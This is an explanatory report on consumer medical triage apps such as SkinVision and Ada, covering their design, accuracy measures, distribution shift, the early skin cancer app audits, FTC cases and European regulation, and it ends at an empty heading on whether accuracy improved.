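# Consumer medical triage apps and what they show about AI outside its test data

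## How triage apps work, and why test accuracy may not carry over

Consumer medical triage apps are phone and web programs that advise the public whether to seek medical care, and how soon. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. The recommended course of action, such as self-care, a routine appointment or a trip to the emergency department, is called the disposition. The two main kinds of app are skin apps, which judge a photograph of a mole or other spot for signs of cancer, and symptom checkers, which base their advice on the user's answers to a series of questions. Makers of both publish accuracy figures from tests on particular lesions or patient cases. Whether those figures hold for other people, phones, skin and complaints depends a good deal on how the apps work.

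### Two designs

SkinVision, an app from an Amsterdam company of the same name, is a typical skin app. According to SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), the user marks the spot on a map of the body and holds the phone 10 to 20 centimetres from the skin. The app takes the picture automatically once the image passes three checks, shown on screen as "In focus", "Detected" and "Clear". The user confirms that the picture is sharp and ticks any symptoms, such as itching or bleeding. The app then returns a risk level. If the risk is high, it advises the user to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks. If the risk is low and the user reported no symptoms, it suggests checking the skin again within three months, and a user who reported symptoms gets a follow-up message some days later.

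The app turns a photograph into a risk level using a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. According to SkinVision's *For Healthcare Professionals* page, its classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images. The company trained it on more than 200,000 pictures that dermatologists had labelled. It learned the visual patterns that go with each label and has no other knowledge of skin cancer. A network like this typically produces a score, and its makers choose the threshold above which a score counts as high risk.

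Symptom checkers rely on what users report in words. With Ada, a widely used checker from Berlin, the user enters some personal details and symptoms, then answers a series of questions. According to Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use* (2026), the app then lists the most likely conditions, each with a level of care ranging from self-care through medical advice and urgent medical advice to emergency care. If the answers suggest a heart attack or suicidal thoughts, the questions stop and a warning to get help immediately appears, although the user can dismiss it and continue. The number of levels varies by product. Kuźnicka's *Instructions for use Medical Guidance Platform* (2024) describes five for the Polish company Infermedica, which separates calling an ambulance from travelling to an emergency department. Of the 22 checkers in the audit *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*,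 five indicated only whether the case was an emergency, and 14 suggested diagnoses as well as advice on where to seek care.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes Ada's algorithm as a Bayesian network, a web of probabilities that connects conditions with the symptoms they tend to cause. A simpler program in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* shows the general idea. Experts give every disease and every symptom a starting confidence value, and the program asks about the symptom with the highest value. A yes raises the values of the diseases connected with that symptom, a no lowers them, and "not sure" changes nothing. The program then removes the symptom, recalculates the remaining values and asks again, until no remaining symptom is likely enough to ask about. Other checkers follow fixed rules that doctors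 wrote. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* traces many of the American ones to protocols that Barton Schmitt and David Thompson wrote for nurses on telephone lines.

Estimates of how many people use symptom checkers vary widely with the sample. El-Osta, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, found that 86% of 634 respondents had used one, mostly the National Health Service's 111 service. But they recruited through an online panel and personal networks, and more than 70% of respondents had degrees. *Characteristics of Users and Nonusers of Symptom Checkers in Germany*, which surveyed 1,084 people chosen to mirror the population, found that 6.5% had used one. In both countries, users were younger than non-users and more often women. Usage figures for skin apps come mainly from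 the companies themselves. SkinVision, for example, reports more than 3 million users.

Nearly all the British users turned to the checker before seeking medical advice. Errors in these apps differ from errors in hospital software because no clinician reviews the advice before the user acts on it. SkinVision is a partial exception, since a panel of dermatologists rechecks pictures that the algorithm marks as risky. The panel doesn't review pictures that the algorithm rates as clearly low risk, so a missed melanoma is the error a human is least likely to catch.

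### Measuring accuracy

Researchers score a test by comparing its results with a reference standard, which they take as the truth. For a mole, the standard may be a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. For a list of symptoms, it is usually the judgement of a panel of doctors.

Sensitivity is the share of people or lesions with the disease that the test flags, and specificity is the share without the disease that it clears. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the *BMJ*, illustrates this trade-off with SkinVision, which at the time had a "moderate" risk level as well as a high one. Counting moderate results as alarms along with high ones raised sensitivity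 by 17 to 57 percentage points and lowered specificity by 11 to 45.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC means that some threshold would separate the cases well, but it doesn't show that the maker chose that threshold.

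Symptom checkers rate urgency on a scale, so they can err in two directions. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. Ada Health tests each update on a large number of vignettes, which are short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer, and tracks both kinds of error.

None of these measures answers the question a user is likely to have, which is whether an alarm is real. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, and it depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease:

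positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In Freeman and colleagues' review, one of the best results for any app was a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79% for melanoma. Suppose 1,000 people each use such an app to check one mole, and 30 of them (3%) have a melanoma. The app flags about 26 of the 30 and misses 4. It also wrongly flags about 204 (21%) of the 970 people without melanoma, so only about 11% of its roughly 230 alarms are right. Now suppose the prevalence is 0.3%, which may be closer to the real rate when anyone can use the app on any spot. Three people have a melanoma, about 209 others get a false alarm, and about 1% of the alarms are right.

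The table also includes the group of 144 lesions on which researchers obtained the 88% and 79% figures. Of these lesions, 26 were melanomas, a prevalence of 18%.

| Prevalence of melanoma | Melanomas per 1,000 | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (the test set) | 180 | 22 | 172 | 48% |
| 3% | 30 | 4 | 204 | 11% |
| 0.3% | 3 | fewer than 1 | 209 | 1% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a flag multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.88 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.2, whatever those odds were beforehand. If they were very low before the flag, they are still low after it.

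The same arithmetic makes the app's reassurance look more informative than it is. At 3% prevalence, about 99.5% of the people the app clears don't have melanoma, but a program that told everyone "low risk" without looking at the picture would be right for 97%.

The 88% figure is fairly imprecise because it is based on only 26 melanomas. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 98%, and at 70% the app would miss 9 of the 30 melanomas instead of 4.

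Prevalence also affects summary scores. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a classifier keeps a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% while the share of diseased cases falls from a half to a tenth. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer into one score, drops from 0.70 to 0.56, even though the classifier is still as good at telling sick from healthy. However, its threshold may have become a bad choice, because the sensible balance between misses and false alarms changes when nearly everyone is healthy.

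### Distribution shift

The falling prevalence in the example is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses *X* for the image and *Y* for the diagnosis. In this notation, a shift is any difference in the joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) between the two settings. This definition covers almost any change, so it helps to ask which part of the distribution has changed.

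An app's inputs may differ from its test data. A photograph that a user takes in a bathroom can look very different from a dermatologist's photograph of the same mole, a difference that Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. Surgical ink is a less obvious source of this shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that skin markings affect the accuracy of dermatology classifiers, and that the practice of marking skin varies between clinics. The people may differ too. The Fitzpatrick scale, often used as a stand-in for skin tone, sorts skin by how it reacts to sun, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). SkinVision advises against using its app on types IV to VI, citing camera limitations.

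The mix of diseases may also differ. In pure prevalence shift, *P*(*Y*) changes while *P*(*X*|*Y*), the way each disease looks, stays the same. The worked example assumed this when it held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but pure prevalence shift is rare in practice. Castro and colleagues note that patients go for biopsy only if their lesion already looks suspicious, so a set of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. The harmless moles in it are the ones that worried a doctor. Ordinary moles at home might be easier to clear, which would raise specificity, but home users also photograph rashes, warts and other things that a melanoma test set leaves out. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, observe that a model can even score better at a new site if easy cases are more common there. Freeman and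 colleagues expected skin apps to do worse among the general public. That seems the safer assumption, but whether accuracy rises or falls has to be measured.

The link between input and diagnosis can also change, so that the same finding comes to mean something else. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a program from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched it off because of spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital, and fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. A symptom checker with fixed probabilities for fever and cough would presumably have run into the same trouble. (A change in prevalence alters what a finding means as well, but by an amount that can be calculated.)

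The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a developer can often correct for prevalence shift by rescaling the model's outputs, but that the same correction may do serious harm if the images have changed. A shift is also not always visible from the outputs. In their tests on sets of 250 mammography exams, a method that compared the model's outputs detected a change in the mix of scanners only 25% of the time, while most methods that compared features of the images detected it at least 80% of the time. A company that monitors only its app's daily share of high-risk results could miss such a change.

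With consumer apps, much of the shift comes from users, because they decide what the system receives. In most of the skin app studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, clinicians picked the lesions, and no study had patients take the photographs. At home the user does both, and may well photograph the wrong mole. SkinVision warns that pictures of one spot, taken in quick succession, can produce different risk levels. Ada Health warns that inaccurate answers can lead to unsuitable advice, and that the checker works best when people enter the symptoms that worry them most, which requires some judgement from someone who is ill. Users also decide when to check. Finlayson and colleagues mention that people with few or no symptoms may seek an assessment after a celebrity's diagnosis, which abruptly lowers prevalence among those tested. Distribution shift does not include what users do after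 the advice appears, such as staying at home after reading "see a doctor", even if the outcome is bad.

### When a fall in accuracy is evidence of shift

To show that distribution shift made a triage app less accurate, researchers need a matched comparison that measures the same version of the app in two settings. They can then attribute a fall in accuracy to the change of setting. Without such a comparison, there are too many other possible explanations for why an app scores worse in real use than in its maker's marketing.

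SkinVision, for example, reports a specificity of 89% on its user population, but it also lists a 2022 validation study by Sangers and colleagues that found 80.1%. We can't tell from these two figures alone why they differ. Users' moles may be easier to recognize as harmless than the study's, the app may have improved between the two measurements, or the two may have used different ways of deciding which moles were harmless.

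Lasko and colleagues list other causes that can look like shift. A model may have learned chance patterns in its training data. Information may also have leaked between the training and test sets. This happened when the developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, first divided their data by image instead of by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both sets. In both cases the original score was too high, so a later score could be lower even if nothing in the world had changed. The definition of the disease may also change. Epic's sepsis program did worse in an outside evaluation at least partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully. This failure was quite different from the one in Michigan.

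Even in a matched comparison, a model may do worse on new cases simply because they are harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes an example from wheat farming. A model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields did worse on photographs of North American fields. However, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are difficult for any model to pick out. *WILDS* therefore also tested a second model, trained partly on North American fields. On the same photographs, the second model averaged 63.3% accuracy and the first 49.6%, a difference that the difficulty of the photographs cannot explain.

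The same check can also rule out shift as the cause of poor accuracy. *WILDS* examined records of police stops in New York, using them to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups, but a shortage of training data on minorities does not seem to explain the gap. Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the predictions were worst, made up more than 90% of the stops, and models trained specifically on the worst-served groups did no better for them. *WILDS* suggests that the records for those groups may have been noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

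Outside auditors cannot retrain a commercial app, so they cannot run this stricter check. They can run a weaker one by asking dermatologists to judge the same photographs. If the dermatologists also struggle, the photographs are probably poor, and a better camera may help more than extra training data.

A single low score, with no other score to compare it with, is even weaker evidence that accuracy failed to carry over. The system may perform badly everywhere, or the test or the reference standard may be flawed. Three of the nine studies in Freeman and colleagues' review compared the app with a dermatologist's recommendation rather than a final diagnosis, and when the two disagree, the dermatologist may be wrong. This problem is worse for symptom checkers because triage has no equivalent of a biopsy, which can usually establish whether a mole was a melanoma. Doctors who read the same case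 do not always agree on how soon the patient should be seen.

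## The first skin cancer apps and their audits, 2011 to 2020

Most skin cancer apps went on sale before anyone outside the companies had checked them. Chuchu, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018) reviewed the apps' accuracy in *Smartphone applications for triaging adults with skin lesions*, written for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. They cited a July 2014 search of the app stores that had found 39 apps, but they could find usable accuracy studies of only five. Most of the early results are single scores, so they seldom show whether an app's accuracy carried over to new cases.

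### Four apps in Pittsburgh

Joel Wolf, Laura Ferris and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published one of the first sizeable tests of skin cancer apps in January 2013. They ran 188 photographs of pigmented lesions through four apps. Clinic staff had photographed the lesions before removing them, and a pathologist had then identified 60 as melanoma and 128 as harmless. Chuchu and colleagues report that Wolf's team started with 390 photographs and rejected more than half because of poor picture quality, recognizable patients or incomplete records. The team also left out lesions with an equivocal diagnosis. According to The Hospitalist's *Don't trust apps to spot skin cancer*, the researchers withheld the apps' names because they wanted to judge such apps in general.

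Three of the apps used algorithms. The fourth sent each picture to a dermatologist.

| App | What counted as an alarm | Melanomas rated | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pictures it could not rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (algorithm) | "Problematic" | 60 | 70% | 39% | 3% |
| 2 (algorithm) | "Melanoma" | 58 | 69% | 37% | 2% |
| 3 (algorithm) | High risk | 59 | 7% | 94% | 9% |
| 3 (algorithm) | High or medium risk | 59 | 54% | 61% | 9% |
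| 4 (dermatologist) | "Atypical" | 54 | 98% | 30% | 15% |

App 3 rated only 4 of 59 melanomas as high risk. It rated many of the others as medium risk, which a user might or might not have acted on. Apps 1 and 2 caught many more melanomas but had poor specificity. App 1 flagged 70% of the melanomas but also 61% of the harmless lesions, so an alarm from it was very weak evidence of melanoma. Melanomas made up 32% of the test set and, according to The Hospitalist, between 33% and 42% of the lesions that each app flagged.

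The service that sent pictures to a dermatologist was the most expensive of the four, at five dollars a picture, and took 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *Skin-Cancer Spotting Apps Miss Their Marks*. The dermatologist missed one melanoma out of 54 and declined to classify six others. If those six count as misses, sensitivity falls to 88%, though a user who is told the picture is unusable at least isn't falsely reassured. The tradeoff for catching nearly every melanoma was that the dermatologist also called 70% of the harmless lesions atypical. However, a doctor had thought all of those lesions worth removing, and both the dermatologist and the algorithms would probably have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary moles.

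The algorithms most likely scored poorly because they were weak to begin with, and distribution shift is a poor explanation. Nobody had measured the same versions in another setting, so there was no evidence that they had performed better elsewhere. The photographs came from a clinic archive instead of a live phone camera, which may have hurt the algorithms somewhat. But Wolf and colleagues had picked apps that accepted existing images, and the pictures were probably sharper than most users would manage. A dermatologist looking at the same pictures separated melanomas from harmless lesions better than any of the algorithms did.

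### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the marketers of two skin cancer apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, with claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could accurately assess melanoma risk, even at an early stage. Users photographed a mole and entered some information about it, and the apps rated the risk as low, medium or high. Health Discovery Corporation had sold MelApp since 2011 for $1.99. Kristi Kimball's company, New Consumer Solutions, launched Mole Detective in January 2012, and it sold for up to $4.99. The FTC also charged Health Discovery Corporation with claiming that science had proved MelApp's accuracy, as the agency noted when it approved the final order.

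Health Discovery Corporation had to pay $17,963, and Kimball and her company $3,930. The settlements barred them from claiming that any device detects melanoma unless they had tested it on people and the results supported the claim. Avrom Lasarow, whose British company had taken over the marketing of Mole Detective in August 2012, settled some months after the others. His settlement carried a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC suspended because he could not pay. The commissioners approved each of these steps by four votes to one.

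The commission based its case on the makers' lack of evidence and reported no accuracy test of its own. Outside tests used tiny samples. Freeman and colleagues' *BMJ* review put MelApp's sensitivity at 25% to 50%, but the two studies behind that range included only seven melanomas in total. Both apps left the market after the commission's investigations. Their makers had advertised an accuracy that nobody had shown in any setting, so these are not examples of apps that worked in the laboratory and then lost accuracy with users.

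### SkinVision in Munich and Eindhoven

SkinVision is the only early app with enough published studies to follow from version to version. *Development of Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer Risk Assessment* (de Carvalho, 2019) traces it back to May 2011. The original algorithm applied fixed rules to fractal measurements, which describe how irregular a pattern is at different scales, and a neural network came much later. SkinVision's makers designed this first algorithm only for pigmented spots and only for melanoma, and first tested it on 600 images against the opinion of two dermatologists.

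Maier and colleagues (2015) ran the first study to check the app against biopsies. At Munich University Hospital, they photographed 195 pigmented lesions at least three times each. They excluded 20 lesions because the pictures were poor or incomplete, and another 31 because the app gave conflicting ratings to different pictures of the same lesion. Among the remaining 144, the app flagged 73% of the 26 melanomas and cleared 83% of the harmless lesions. Dermatologists who examined the same lesions in person caught 85% of the melanomas and cleared 97% of the harmless lesions.

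Those exclusions removed 14 of the original sample's 40 melanomas, as Chuchu and colleagues point out. The app caught 19 of the remaining 26. Its sensitivity across all 40 would have been 48% if it had missed all 14 excluded melanomas and 83% if it had caught them all. There is little reason to assume that the app would catch a lesion it rates differently from one picture to the next.

Researchers at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven then tried the app on a broader mix of lesions. In *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions*, Thissen, Udrea and colleagues (2017) photographed 341 pigmented and nonpigmented lesions and kept the last 108 for testing. Of these, 35 were cancers or precursors of cancer. The original algorithm flagged 26% of the 35 and about 25% of the harmless lesions (a specificity of 75%), so its ratings barely helped to distinguish dangerous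 lesions from harmless ones in this group of patients.

The drop from 73% to 26% with the same algorithm is the closest thing to a matched comparison in the early literature. It is a clear example of distribution shift, because the new lesions included psoriasis, inflamed hair follicles, scars and common cancers without pigment, and the algorithm's rules were not written for any of them.

But the studies differed in their target condition as well as their lesions, which limits what the two percentages can show. In Munich a correct alarm meant a melanoma. In Eindhoven it could also mean a basal cell carcinoma, a squamous cell carcinoma or one of two precursors, and these made up 32 of the 35 lesions that the app should have flagged. If the app had never been able to recognize basal cell carcinomas, missing them in Eindhoven would not show that it had become worse. On melanoma alone, the app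 caught 19 of 26 in Munich and 1 of 3 in Eindhoven. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether the app had become worse at detecting melanoma, the task its makers built it for. The Munich study also excluded bad pictures, while Thissen and colleagues kept every picture in the analysis, which may explain part of the gap.

Users don't know which kind of spot they have, and to someone with a basal cell carcinoma it makes no difference whether the app failed at its task or was never meant to detect that cancer. The distinction matters to developers because a change in the mix of lesions calls for training on the new mix, which is roughly what happened next.

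Thissen and colleagues recalibrated the algorithm on the first 233 Eindhoven lesions. On the 108 test lesions, sensitivity rose from 26% to 71% while specificity fell from 75% to 56%. The app now flagged 71% of dangerous lesions and 44% of harmless ones, compared with 26% and 25% before, so recalibration had done more than lower the threshold for alarms. On the old Munich pictures, the new version's sensitivity for melanoma rose to 88%, while specificity fell slightly to 79%.

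The researchers then added a questionnaire about the lesion's texture, colour, shape, size and symptoms, which raised sensitivity to 80% and specificity to 78%. With the answers, the app caught three more of the 35 dangerous lesions and cleared 16 more of the 73 harmless ones. Much of the final accuracy therefore came from what people reported about their skin, and people at home may answer such questions less carefully than patients in a dermatology department.

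| Version | Lesions tested | What it had to flag | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Munich, 144 pigmented | 26 melanomas | 73% | 83% |
| Original | Eindhoven, 108 of all kinds | 35 cancers and precursors | 26% | 75% |
| Recalibrated | Munich, 144 pigmented | 26 melanomas | 88% | 79% |
| Recalibrated | Eindhoven, 108 of all kinds | 35 cancers and precursors | 71% | 56% |
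| Recalibrated, with questionnaire | Eindhoven, 108 of all kinds | 35 cancers and precursors | 80% | 78% |

For a while, SkinVision used the result in the last row as its headline figure. The app was tested on lesions from the same department that had supplied the lesions for its recalibration, so the result doesn't show how the app would perform elsewhere. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for the 80% runs from 63% to 92%.

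### The 95% figure

By 2018 SkinVision had replaced the fixed rules with machine learning. *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions* (Udrea, Mitra and colleagues, 2019) described a classifier trained on 131,873 photographs that 31,449 users had taken and dermatologists had rated. One network separated the lesion from the surrounding skin, and a second program sorted it as high or low risk using 24 measures of colour, texture and shape. The new version flagged 271 of 285 cancers and precursors as high risk, a sensitivity of 95.1%, and rated 78.3% of 6,000 harmless lesions low risk.

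SkinVision publicized the result widely. DigitalHealth.London's *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer* included a company description that rated the app "well above" a general practitioner, whose sensitivity it gave as 60%. The figure for doctors came from other studies of different patients, so the two numbers can't be usefully compared. SkinVision also employed Udrea, and de Carvalho lists the company as a sponsor of the Munich, Eindhoven and 2019 studies.

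The more serious objections concern where the lesions came from. Of the 285 cancers and precursors, 195 were from the Munich and Eindhoven studies, where experts had photographed patients in a clinic. The other 90 were melanomas from SkinVision's own users. The company messaged users when a dermatologist confirmed a high-risk rating or disagreed with the algorithm, but most never replied. Only 338 cases came with a pathology report, and the researchers drew the 90 from the 178 melanomas among them. A melanoma that both the earlier algorithm and the dermatologist had mistaken for a harmless mole was therefore unlikely to be included. Freeman and colleagues warn that this would inflate the sensitivity if the included melanomas were easier to recognize.

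The filter also weakens an otherwise valuable comparison. The same version of the app caught 92% of the users' melanomas and 94% of those from the clinics, and Udrea and colleagues took this as a sign that lay photography need not reduce accuracy. They may be right, but the filter had removed the users' melanomas that were most likely to show a difference.

No one confirmed that the 6,000 lesions counted as harmless were harmless. A dermatologist had rated each user's photograph low risk without a biopsy, examination or follow-up, so some may have been melanomas that both the dermatologist and the app missed. The selection also made the test easier, because it excluded harmless lesions that dermatologists had rated high risk. They gave that rating to 7,415 of the 65,747 photographs from that summer, many of which presumably showed harmless moles that looked alarming. If all 7,415 were harmless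 and the app flagged every one, its specificity across the summer's photographs would be about 69% instead of 78%.

The Munich and Eindhoven studies had supplied both cancers and harmless lesions, including more than 200 harmless lesions confirmed by pathologists. Udrea and colleagues used the cancers but left out the harmless lesions, arguing that lesions from a clinic are mostly high-risk and so a poor guide to specificity among users. That is a fair reason not to rely on them alone, but leaving them out meant that sensitivity and specificity came from different groups of people. An app that flagged every picture taken in a hospital would have scored 100% on the hospital cancers. Without the harmless clinic lesions, nobody can tell how much of the improvement on the clinic cancers came from better recognition and how much from flagging clinic photographs more readily.

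The database also excluded Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, spots near scars or under nails, and broken skin such as ulcers. Sangers and colleagues later tested the app prospectively and measured a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4%.

### The *BMJ* review

Freeman and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2019 and found nine studies good enough to include. The studies covered six named apps and a few unnamed ones. Six studies, with 725 lesions in total, compared the apps mainly with biopsy results, and the other three, with 407 lesions in total, compared them with a dermatologist's advice. Individual studies had between 15 and 199 lesions. Different apps sometimes gave conflicting advice about the same lesion.

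Hardly any of this testing resembled the way people use these apps. Clinicians chose the lesions in five studies, and two others did not report who chose them. In the remaining two, both Dutch, patients chose up to two spots they wanted checked. (According to the review's abstract, clinicians selected the lesions, but that is not true of these two studies.) Researchers took the photographs in seven studies and used archived pictures in the other two. Several studies included only pigmented lesions, which excluded the 2% to 8% of melanomas with little or no pigment.

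The two studies in which patients chose the lesions come closest to ordinary use. In one, at a pigmented lesion clinic, SkinVision rated as high risk only 25% of the lesions for which a dermatologist wanted a biopsy. In the other, which recruited visitors to a national skin cancer day, the app flagged 67% of the lesions that the dermatologist considered malignant or premalignant. These percentages are based on eight and nine lesions respectively, and on a dermatologist's opinion rather than a diagnosis. Although the results are not reassuring, they are too imprecise to show that letting patients choose makes an app less accurate.

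The skin cancer day also produced the review's highest rate of unusable pictures. Even with up to five attempts per lesion and a researcher holding the phone, the app could not rate 90 of 199 lesions, or 45%. In another study the rate was 40%. Six of the nine studies left such lesions out when they calculated accuracy, and Freeman and colleagues argue that this probably made the apps look better than they were. Lesions that are hard to photograph include large ones, ulcerated ones and those in skin folds, so omitting them skews the sample. Some studies also excluded lesions that were hard to diagnose, or for which the app had given conflicting results.

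An unusable picture is a milder failure than a wrong answer, since the app gives no reassurance. The harm depends on what the user does next. Seeing a doctor instead wastes only a few minutes, but giving up, or photographing a neighbouring mole that is easier to capture, may do much more harm. The nine studies could not show what users would do next, because none of them left the phone with the user.

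Freeman and colleagues concluded that people could not rely on the apps to detect every melanoma or other skin cancer, which follows directly from the cancers the apps missed. They also expected the apps to perform worse in real use, but that was still a prediction.

The abstract also gives SkinVision's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 78% straight after mentioning three studies with 267 lesions, but both figures come from the 108 Eindhoven lesions alone. The *BMJ* corrected the paper two weeks after publication because Freeman and colleagues had confused two apps. They had treated SkinScan, an app tested on 15 lesions in 2014, as the skinScan app that the company TeleSkin was selling in Europe. The tested app was a forerunner of SkinVision, and it had rated one of five melanomas as medium risk and none as high risk. The correction left TeleSkin's app with no published, peer-reviewed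 accuracy study.

### The defence that the software had improved

De Carvalho and co-authors, one of them a SkinVision employee and two with looser ties to the company, had answered this kind of criticism in the 2019 article, before the *BMJ* review appeared. They argued that the unfavourable findings might already be out of date, citing the Cochrane review, which came out in December 2018 but covered only studies published before August 2016. They also blamed small and selective samples, and pointed out that the critics had tested the algorithm without the dermatologists who had been checking its results since 2016.

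This argument has some merit. According to the company, the share of users' pictures that the app failed to rate fell from 26% in 2016 to 2% in 2018, after improvements to the algorithm and to the camera's automatic quality checks. That makes the 45% from the skin cancer day look like a poor guide to later versions. The app also did change from fixed rules to machine learning, and the new version detected 37 of the 40 Munich melanomas, including those that the original study had dropped. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that apps keep changing and that the published studies did not state which version of the algorithm they had tested.

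If an update makes earlier results irrelevant, that includes the good ones, and the only evidence for the newest version at the time was the company's own study, which used selected cancers and lesions presumed harmless without confirmation. The point about dermatologists describes the service accurately, but in the Pittsburgh result, too, the app that worked was the one with a doctor behind it. The advertised 95% was a figure for the algorithm, and a human check makes the whole service safer without making the algorithm more accurate.

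### How the apps reached the European market

In Europe a medical device needs a CE mark, which means that it meets the legal requirements for sale. Under the Medical Device Directive, which has since been replaced, smartphone apps of this kind were in class 1, for low-risk devices. Freeman and colleagues explain that the maker of a class 1 device could apply the mark itself after showing that the product met the directive's "essential requirements". Independent inspection organizations, which the EU calls notified bodies, did not necessarily have to examine the device first.

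TeleSkin's skinScan carried the CE mark and was on sale in Europe, Australia and New Zealand with little published evidence behind it. SkinVision had published studies, but it could use the same light procedure to get the mark, and the publicity for its 95% result used the mark as a selling point. A buyer could easily mistake the mark for an official verdict on accuracy. Freeman and colleagues judged that the procedure did not adequately protect the public. Classing the apps as low-risk does seem hard to defend when a false "low risk" result can delay the treatment of a melanoma.

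The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, closed much of this gap. It can place diagnostic apps in higher classes, and a notified body must then inspect them before sale. The regulation was due to apply fully from May 2020, but the EU postponed this by a year during the COVID-19 pandemic. SkinVision now states in *Advancing Skin Cancer Detection with Clinical Evidence* that its app is approved under the regulation in class IIa, one step above the old class.

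The Hospitalist reported that Wolf and colleagues had complained in 2013 that no regulator in the United States oversaw skin cancer apps. By the time of the *BMJ* review, the American regulatory process was stricter than the European one. The Food and Drug Administration considered whether an app could endanger a patient if it failed to work as intended, and it had approved no app that rates the risk of skin cancer. SkinVision was then on sale almost everywhere except the United States and Canada.

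## Symptom checkers and the limits of written test cases, 2015 to 2025

Symptom checkers leave no photograph or tissue sample for an auditor to re-examine, so researchers have mostly tested them on written vignettes, usually about invented patients. This method is cheap and gives every program the same cases, but it means that most published accuracy figures for symptom checkers are based on invented cases rather than real patients.

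### The 2015 audit

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) carried out the first large audit in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They compiled 45 vignettes and entered them in 23 free programs. Fifteen vignettes called for emergency care (such as a blood clot in the lung), 15 for an ordinary appointment (such as an ear infection) and 15 for self-care (such as a cold). The programs put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of the evaluations and in their first 20 suggestions in 58%. Their triage advice was correct in 57% of evaluations overall, with 80% correct for emergencies, 55% for non-emergencies and 33% for self-care cases.

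The accuracy of individual programs ranged from 33% to 78%. A program could score 33% without any medical knowledge by always recommending emergency care, because a third of the cases were emergencies. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a later analysis of the data, found that one checker, iTriage, did this. Like iTriage, three other programs never recommended self-care, and excluding all four raises accuracy on self-care cases from 33% to 46%.

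The overall 57% also depends on the test cases being split equally among the three levels of urgency. If 5% of an app's real users had an emergency, 45% needed an appointment and 50% could look after themselves, the programs would be right for only about 45% of these users, assuming the same accuracy at each level.

Jason Maude, the founder of Isabel, one of the checkers in the audit, objected that Semigran and colleagues had misunderstood what the tools were for. In *Re*, a response on the *BMJ*'s website, Maude (2015) argued that they mainly help patients to become better informed and to ask their doctor the right questions. That is a reasonable defence of a long list of possible diagnoses, but it works less well for triage, because a person who reads "self-care" may never see a doctor to ask. Maude also complained that the test cases were too medical. More than 90% of the cases patients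 entered in Isabel had four to six symptoms in everyday language, whereas many vignettes also listed symptoms that the patient did not have.

Semigran's co-author Ateev Mehrotra agreed that the exact diagnosis often matters less than the urgency. Someone with a fever, headache, stiff neck and confusion needs an emergency department whether the cause is meningitis or encephalitis. The programs that were best at diagnosis were not the best at triage. According to *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (Medical Xpress, 2015), a Harvard Medical School press release, the researchers considered the checkers roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines used by doctors' practices, and better than a web search. In other studies, web searches for urgent symptoms had led to advice to seek emergency care only 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the checkers.

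These comparisons are rough, because nobody had tested telephone nurses or a search engine on the same 45 cases. In an accompanying editorial, *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, Wyatt (2015) saw a use for the tools where clinical help is hard to reach, as on a plane or an oil rig, and for people too shy to telephone. But he thought few doctors would want politicians to treat the tools as a cheap substitute for out-of-hours care.

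*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers et al., 2019) reports a comparison on largely the same vignettes, in which doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 72% of cases and symptom checkers did so in 34%.

### Whether accuracy improved

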